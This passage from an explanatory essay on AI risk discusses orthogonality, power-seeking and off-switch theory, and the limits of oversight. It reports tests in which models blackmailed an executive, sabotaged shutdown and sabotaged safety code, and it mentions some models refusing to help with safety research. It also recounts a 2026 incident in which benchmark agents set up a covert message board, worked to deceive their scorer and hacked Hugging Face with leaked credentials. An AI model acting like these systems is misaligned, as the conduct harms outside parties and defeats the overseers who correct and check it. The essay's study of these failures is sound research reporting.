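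Bostrom's critics can draw on Immanuel Kant's view that reason itself requires morality. If so, a more rational being should see more clearly what is right and act on it, and a superintelligence would not destroy humanity to calculate pi. Bostrom answered that his thesis concerns intelligence, not rationality in this richer sense. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system could plan superbly without being able to understand them.

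*The Domain of Orthogonality* disputes this answer, arguing that moral truths with the power to motivate would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence that Bostrom allows. That may be right, but this Kantian reply is reassuring only if such truths exist, an AI grasps them in a way that motivates it, and they forbid harming us. Language models can already describe what a good person would do in a difficult situation, but whether they act on that description depends on their training.

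Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reconstruct the argument for existential risk as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that the first is about general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

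Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. If intelligence means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and a greater intellect should be able to do the same. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it has no information about anything outside the game and poses no threat. Müller and Cannon ask how such a system would step outside the frame its designers gave it.

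Since 2021, developers have built agents that write programs, search the web and operate other software, so AI systems are no longer limited to domains as narrow as a board game. Working in these broader domains does not seem to require ethical reflection. To be out of human control, a system has to be better than people at planning in the real world, including predicting what people will do, but this is still instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals the system has.

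The point about reflection is harder to dismiss, because people do change their goals by thinking about them. But they judge a goal by other things they care about, and a system that cared only about counting sand would have nothing else to judge that goal by. A system with several conflicting goals might well revise some of them, but the result would depend on which goals outweighed the others, and could easily be a goal its designers had not intended. Reflection might therefore improve a system's goals, but it is also another way premise 2 could turn out to be true.

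### Instrumental goals

A wrong goal can be harmless, as when a program drives a virtual boat in circles. Wrong goals are still a concern because systems with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying operational and gaining resources, which help with almost anything.

Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives*, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In his talk, he applied the idea to the chess robot. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own measure, and a sufficiently capable robot would act to prevent it. It would also copy itself to other machines and take others' resources, because its goal covers only chess.

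Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He attached conditions to most of them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence. Seeking resources may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology, or for one whose equally powerful rivals already hold them. His argument is strongest for a superintelligence without rivals, which could gain resources easily and use them for almost any purpose.

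Other philosophers dispute the second item. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because someone who gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal he has. This shows that giving up a goal need not be irrational, but not that a system would be indifferent to the prospect. A system planning now for a future full of chess can predict that there will be less chess if somebody changes its goal.

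All of this assumes a system that plans consistently. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would become consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and money travelling in circles. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that nobody exploits may lose very little by staying inconsistent. A more practical reason to expect consistency is that developers want agents to finish long projects and reward them for doing so.

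LeCun and Pinker think this line of thought confuses intelligence with ambition. In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people and other animals have a drive to survive and dominate because, unlike machines, they evolved. Pinker has argued that people who expect AI to seek mastery are projecting the psychology of the competitive male onto intelligence in general.

Omohundro and Bostrom do not assume that AI would have a drive to dominate, as many films do. Bostrom's paper begins with a warning against attributing human motives to machines, and he disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun with the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Even without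 a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. Bostrom had also considered limited goals, imagining an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. But it would keep counting only if doing so took away nothing it values, so even a small penalty for time or effort would eventually stop it.

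LeCun's reply therefore works if designers can give a system limited goals and the right safeguards, but reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation are reasons to doubt that they can do this reliably. The original error lies in the system's final goal, not in instrumental goals such as acquiring resources. A system whose final goal included a proper concern for people would seek resources only in ways that respected them, but a capable system whose goal lacks that concern has reasons to treat people as an obstacle or a source of materials.

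### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. In a toy version, a system must choose between shutting down and staying on. Shutting down leads to a single end state, which it can never leave. Staying on lets it choose any one of nine other end states, which are also permanent. Each of the ten end states has a reward drawn independently at random from the same range. The system plans perfectly, and its only goal is to maximize the reward of the end state it reaches.

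If a system can reach one end state by shutting down and nine by staying on, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, then staying on leads to the best one nine times in ten. A system that seeks the highest reward will therefore usually stay on, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

The argument also works without random draws. Any ten different rewards can be assigned to the ten end states in many ways, and for each assignment that makes shutting down best, there are nine that make staying on best. Each of the nine comes from swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other end states. Turner and colleagues used such swaps to prove a more general result: if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour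 the second.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power roughly as the reward a perfect planner could expect from a position, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, a position with one possible end state has a power of 1/2, one with two has 2/3, and one with nine has 9/10. An AI system that stays on can usually reach more end states than one that is shut down, so staying on gives it more power and is usually the best choice.

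A more vivid example is Pac-Man with the normal scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single "game over" state, but a player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards to these states make it best to avoid the ghost, even though few resemble the normal scoring.

The result depends on the system being far-sighted. If the system in the toy case counted only the next reward, it would compare the shutdown state with the junction, and the odds would be even. The theorem also covers only perfect planners in finite environments that they can observe completely. No trained model is a perfect planner, and the real world is not a finite list of known states. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over beyond these conditions, and conjecture, without proof, that far-sighted optimal systems would tend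 to gather resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a planner would usually avoid being switched off, but not that it would take over the world.

### Random goals and trained goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory and found a much weaker tendency than Bostrom's argument needs. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome, and asked which choices those desires would make rational.

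Gallow proved that, for any two options in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more options, small biases can appear, including one towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results averages good ones with bad ones, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst. In one illustration, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three options and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. Gallow found two further biases when Sia makes a series of decisions, one towards keeping her present desires and the other towards options that leave her more choices later.

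He found no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. Staying alive may even leave more to chance than dying, if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world. A bias towards a choice also need not make that choice likely. If Sia has a hundred options, a 2% chance of choosing a particular one is twice its equal share but still small.

Gallow's result for pairs of options is compatible with the toy case. The odds are even between shutdown and any one of the other nine end states, but nine to one against shutdown when all nine are taken together. Many different plans can begin with the same step, such as staying on, so that step can be likely even if no particular plan is. Gallow accepts a bias of this kind when he finds that Sia tends to keep her choices open, but he denies that this is the same as gaining power in the ordinary sense.

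Gallow also separates the claim that resources would be useful to Sia from the claim that she would pursue them, though people often treat the two as one. Being a billionaire would be useful, but most people don't try to become one because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. Likewise, Sia might not find useful resources worth the trouble of getting. If her only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay her. Some people reply that a superintelligence would find resources easy to acquire. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what Sia wants, which the thesis assumes we don't know. This seems too strong, because time is limited for almost any agent with something to do, and a more capable agent needs less of it to get the same resources. But he is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself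 show that a system would seek it.

Discussing a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said that the place to object was how he spread probability over Sia's desires. This is also where his result and the toy case are furthest from real AI, because developers do not draw goals at random. As Gallow notes, a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want. Turner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. We can therefore infer little about the few rewards that developers use from a theorem about most possible rewards.

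Trained goals could be more or less dangerous than random ones. Training for helpfulness should make most of the bizarre goals in these thought experiments very unlikely. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that turned the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has now helped to prove it without attempting anything like that. But Claude did not have the means to take over a planet, so this is weak evidence about how a system with those means would behave.

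The long projects that developers care about most benefit from money, computing power and continued access to other systems far more reliably than a random goal does. An agent that finds a way round obstacles finishes more of its tasks and earns more reward, and sometimes the obstacle is a restriction that somebody put there on purpose. Developers can also reward agents for respecting restrictions and stopping when told to. Whether an agent learns to respect restrictions or get round them depends on how developers balance these rewards and whether they notice when it breaks the rules.

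## Why its designers might be unable to correct it

Premise 3 is that people may be unable to correct an AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended. Staff can usually switch off today's models, because the models run on their company's computers. This may not work with a much more capable system, which could need to stay on to achieve its goal and be able to prevent a shutdown. People may also fail to realise that they should switch a system off, like Wiener's operator, who has a working switch but gets no signal to use it.

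### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that remain uncertain about what people want rests on a small game-theory model that he helped develop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action on a person's behalf. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know exactly what that is.

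Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is the real one, waiting leads to +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, an average of 6. The robot therefore waits and leaves the switch alone. The same arithmetic gives these values for other cases:

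| The robot's estimate | The person's decision | Act at once | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Always right | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | Always right | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Certain of +10 | Always right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain of +10 | Wrongly stops it one time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Toss of a coin | −2 | 0 | −1 |

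Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because it learns which from the person's decision. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, from 6 in the first row to 1 in the second and 0 in the third. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the robot learns nothing from the decision and does better to switch itself off.

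The danger comes from pairing a confident robot with a fallible person. In the fourth row, the robot expects to lose 1 by waiting, so it bypasses the person. It would do this even if it were not completely certain. Suppose the person wrongly blocks one good action in ten and wrongly allows one bad action in ten. Waiting then loses the robot 1 on average when the action is good and saves it 18 when the action is bad, so the robot waits only if it puts the chance of harm above one in nineteen, or about 5%. Sometimes bypassing the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. When a robot is certain, ignoring the switch does harm only if the robot is wrong, because it then takes the −20 action and nobody can stop it.

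To solve this, designers would need to make the robot uncertain by the right amount, because a robot that is as uncertain as possible is much less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Even then, the uncertainty may not last. The game consists of a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence might learn so much about people that it had little left to gain by asking them.

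A perfectly rational person can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to a robot that knows things the person doesn't, and finds that the best strategy sometimes involves the robot avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

More basically, the game assumes that the robot already has the right final goal, which is to serve the person. Premise 2 is that designers may fail to give it that goal. A system with a different goal could learn what people want from their use of the off switch and still have no reason to act on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise argues that the case for deferring does not apply to an agent that treats its goal as settled, because human intervention is then only an obstacle. The game therefore shows that not every intelligent system must resist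 shutdown, but it does not show how to build one that won't.

Other designs do not depend on uncertainty. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to being switched off, but the best they achieved was an agent with no preference between disabling its off switch and pressing it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, which would remove their reason to resist shutdown. Developers would still have to train those preferences into a real system and find out whether they had succeeded.

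### The supervision gap

The off switch is valuable in the game because the person can tell a good action from a bad one. People often can't do this when the work is beyond their ability. Supervision is hardest where no tool like Lean can check the work and bad results take a long time to appear.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. It gives an example from nineteenth-century physics, when physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned this belief only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The mistake did no lasting damage, because physicists could keep experimenting until they found it. Deciding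 whether a powerful AI system is safe is a similar task, but a mistake could be disastrous before anyone finds it.

When people cannot judge an AI system's work directly, they rely on tests, the system's own explanations and other AI systems, any of which can mislead them.

Developers cannot safely give a system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in simulated situations, and then judge how far the result applies outside the test. A system that can tell when it is being tested might also behave better then than at other times.

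A good explanation lets people follow reasoning they could not have produced. But training on human approval also rewards explanations that merely look right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some correct explanations may use concepts that no person understands, and a reviewer could not tell such explanations from nonsense.

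Using AI to check AI is already common, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem and later worked at Google DeepMind, said a researcher at a frontier laboratory had told him that people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves, but built another AI system to monitor the first. His account is second-hand and may describe only one team. The practice can be sensible, because an AI monitor can read far more than a person can.

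Using several monitors gives less protection if they make the same mistakes. If three monitors each miss one problem in ten, independently, only one problem in a thousand gets past all three. If they have the same blind spots, one in ten still does. AI systems often share training data and methods, and copies of one model share everything, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more correlated than those of human reviewers.

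Researchers have proposed using AI to help people judge difficult work, an approach called scalable oversight. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue about an answer until they narrow their disagreement to a single step, and a person judges only that step. This helps if the steps are easier to judge than the whole answer. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate is enough for safety research, because experts would still disagree about some steps, and existing methods do not include a way to combine many uncertain findings that rest on shared assumptions.

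### The argument from a single chance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can't tolerate gaps in their supervision of a superintelligence, because they couldn't find and repair their mistakes later. In their view, developers can test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, because a failed test after that would leave nobody to learn from it. The methods must therefore work the first time developers use them on an AI that could prevent correction.

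Bostrom worries that a misaligned system might behave well until people could no longer stop it, and more testing cannot remove that worry. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces part of an online supplement to the book. The supplement compares such tests to letting your co-worker Bob play dictator of your town to see whether he could safely rule the country, when Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out. It accepts that a good enough theory of how an AI system thinks could let people use tests to predict how the system would behave once they could no longer stop it, but the theory itself would be untested in that situation.

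*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) uses space probes to show how such projects fail. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to preserve its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates. Being able to send updates had made the lander easier to repair, but engineers could not use them to fix this error. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had leaked and built up over eleven months without gravity, conditions that tests on Earth had not fully reproduced.

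These examples show that careful engineers who understand the physics can still fail on the first attempt, but not how often they do. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the faulty update, and Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt. They had practised in conditions similar enough to the real ones to make this possible. Yudkowsky would answer that AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), however, he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible for human science to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

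### Gradual progress and rival systems

The most common reply is that AI will become more capable gradually, so its failures will come while people can still correct them. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier (2025) argues that we will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. She thinks the single-chance argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, after which experience with earlier systems would be useless.

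Yudkowsky denies this. He writes that Germany's invasion of France in 1940 was also continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions. He accepts that people will learn something from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. He is right that gradual progress still reaches a point where correction can fail, but the danger at that point depends partly on speed, because slower progress leaves more time to learn from weaker systems.

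In the LessWrong discussion, an alignment researcher suggests that AI systems might progress gradually from doing an intern's work to a senior employee's, and later perhaps a mayor's. Systems that tended to deceive people and pursue their own ends would have to hide this perfectly at every stage, while still failing at plenty of other tasks. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects visible failures that grow in size, so a disaster would mean that people had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

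This is a good reason to expect warnings, but warnings help only if people find the cause. Others worry that developers will patch each visible failure and treat the falling failure rate as progress, while the underlying fault remains. A patch that only teaches a system to avoid detectable misbehaviour could make things worse, because the system would look safer than it was.

Both sides can agree that correction becomes impossible after some point, yet disagree about the odds of getting past it safely. A researcher commenting on Yudkowsky's post suggests assigning each new level of capability some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, which preparation with weaker systems can lower. With invented numbers, ten levels at a 2% risk each give a total risk of about 18%, while ten at 0.2% give about 2%. The argument that we get only one chance shows that testing cannot bring this risk to zero,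 but we can't determine from it, or from the observation that progress is gradual, which total is closer to the real risk.

Another reply is that there will be many AI systems keeping one another in check. If several have similar abilities, perhaps none could defeat both people and its rivals. Yudkowsky answers that superintelligent systems could negotiate an arrangement that suited all of them and left people out. He assumes that none of them is aligned. If some were, they would have a reason to expose the others, and people would have much more capable help. But rivals trained in similar ways may be misaligned in similar ways, just as monitors may share blind spots, so the number of systems matters less than how different they are.

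### Automating alignment research

Some developers hope that AI will do the alignment research. Each generation would help align a slightly more capable successor, so people would never have to supervise a superintelligence without AI help.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in August. They chose ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and continue for up to 48 hours.

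Chen and colleagues scored each agent's method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. They combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve one of the benchmarks. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

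For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

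In a smaller experiment that came closer to the long-term plan, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year. Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The result is some evidence that a weaker model can help align a slightly stronger one, but little evidence about whether this would work across a large gap.

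Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 did much of the checking as well as the research, so the checker may have had the same blind spots as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

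The experiment worked because people had already identified the ten failures and built tests for them. If nobody knows about a failure, an agent has no test to improve against, and if the failure appears only after days of work, feedback is slow. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where success is easier to measure. If AI speeds up both kinds of research, safety methods could improve and still fall further behind capability.

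Bowkis and colleagues identify a problem that could arise even if the AIs doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone. Somebody must eventually combine all the findings into a judgement that the next system is safe. If ten papers supported that judgement but all depended on the same false assumption, a reviewer who treated them as independent would be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would supervise AI systems on these tasks, and experts would then count the errors the non-experts missed. This would measure how well a method of oversight works when the supervisors are less capable than the system, while there are still people who can check the answers.

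## What tests and incidents with present systems show

Premises 2 and 3 predict two behaviours that researchers can look for in today's models: pursuing something nobody asked for and interfering with attempts to stop it. Researchers have staged situations that encourage both. A real case followed in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company's computers while trying to pass a test.

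### Staged situations

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns from it that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Lynch and colleagues also tested the threat of replacement separately from a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either alone could lead to blackmail, but with neither, the models almost never tried it. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage lowered the rates, but not to zero.

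The researchers wrote the scenario, placing the affair and the replacement plan side by side in a short set of emails and ruling out milder responses. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply have continued the plot. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against that explanation, because if the model had only been continuing a story, recognising the test should not have made it behave so much better. The same result also makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

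Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. While a model worked through a series of maths problems, it received a warning that its computer would shut down before it finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they also told the model to finish the problems. When they added a statement that shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared. The model seems to have been protecting its task, as Russell's coffee robot does, but unlike the robot it allowed the shutdown when clearly told to.

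In a third experiment, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how such behaviour might arise in training. They published the results in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Further training on conversations made it look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

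When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also learns to act like the sort of character who cheats. Because the researchers supplied the documents and picked tasks with known weaknesses, their experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

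Results from 2026 are mixed. In a case study, the UK's AI Security Institute tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and confirmed no sabotage of safety research, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with that research. In September, The Next Web reported on the Institute's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. In a simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

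Those two figures count completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often its attempts succeed. The difference between them therefore does not by itself show a growing willingness to break rules. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded almost every time and Sol about one time in five, and the whole difference would be in skill.

### The Hugging Face incident

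In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known flaw and instructions to break in only through that flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the most that the models could do.

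Many of the tasks had no solution because the flaw in question did not allow a break-in. The benchmark's designers, who had not intended this, estimated the share at 30–40%. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

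OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days, and invited three outside researchers to study what the agents did: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal service for installing software, and that it could leave messages there. Other agents found the messages and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

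According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents found a way to cheat on any task within four hours, by calculating its flag without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and inferred that a scorer would also examine how they got the flag, so they spent the following days trying to deceive a check that OpenAI had not put in place.

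The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that some of the company's users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. A day later the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

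Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Axios' *OpenAI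 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes related warning signs that OpenAI had seen in the preceding weeks.

### What the agents were after

The main evidence about the agents' motives is their chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote out before acting. From about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model's labels gave the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's own report emphasises the search for solutions.

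The investigators' interpretation helps explain the agents' behavior on the impossible tasks, which had no legitimate answer to steal. Once an agent had concluded that its task was impossible, its only chance of a passing score was to deceive the scorer. Wiener worried about a machine that would win on points without achieving what the points represent, and these agents worked for days on a plan to do this.

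The transcripts also show agents writing that they were breaking the rules, contrary to Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed restraint. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another blocked a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The agent that blocked the email had itself found the stolen credentials. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none tried.

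The hope that AI systems would expose one another's misbehaviour was not met here, but the conditions were the least favourable, since about 95% of the agents were copies of one model.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. One agent could have kept working for much longer, but considered ending its run early so that the others could learn what the scorer did, and agreed after they urged it to. This does not look like a drive to survive or the simple pursuit of their own scores. OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that the habit carried over to unofficial channels. If so, this is goal misgeneralisation that would have been hard to foresee, because helping other agents is useful in the setting where the models learned to do it.

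OpenAI also traces the cheating to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In its training records, OpenAI found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had become more common while the research model was being trained. MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately set up a similar situation, but they had also planted documents to teach the cheats. OpenAI cannot say how much the cheating contributed to the attack, because it had no comparison model trained in the same way without the rewarded cheating.

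OpenAI limited the outside investigation to seven questions and to the period up to 13 July, although its agents went on to compromise the company's own systems after that date. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company and could not run the research model. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack and could share the agents' blind spots. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that this method would fail if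 the models really were scheming together.

### Whether the agents had a will of their own

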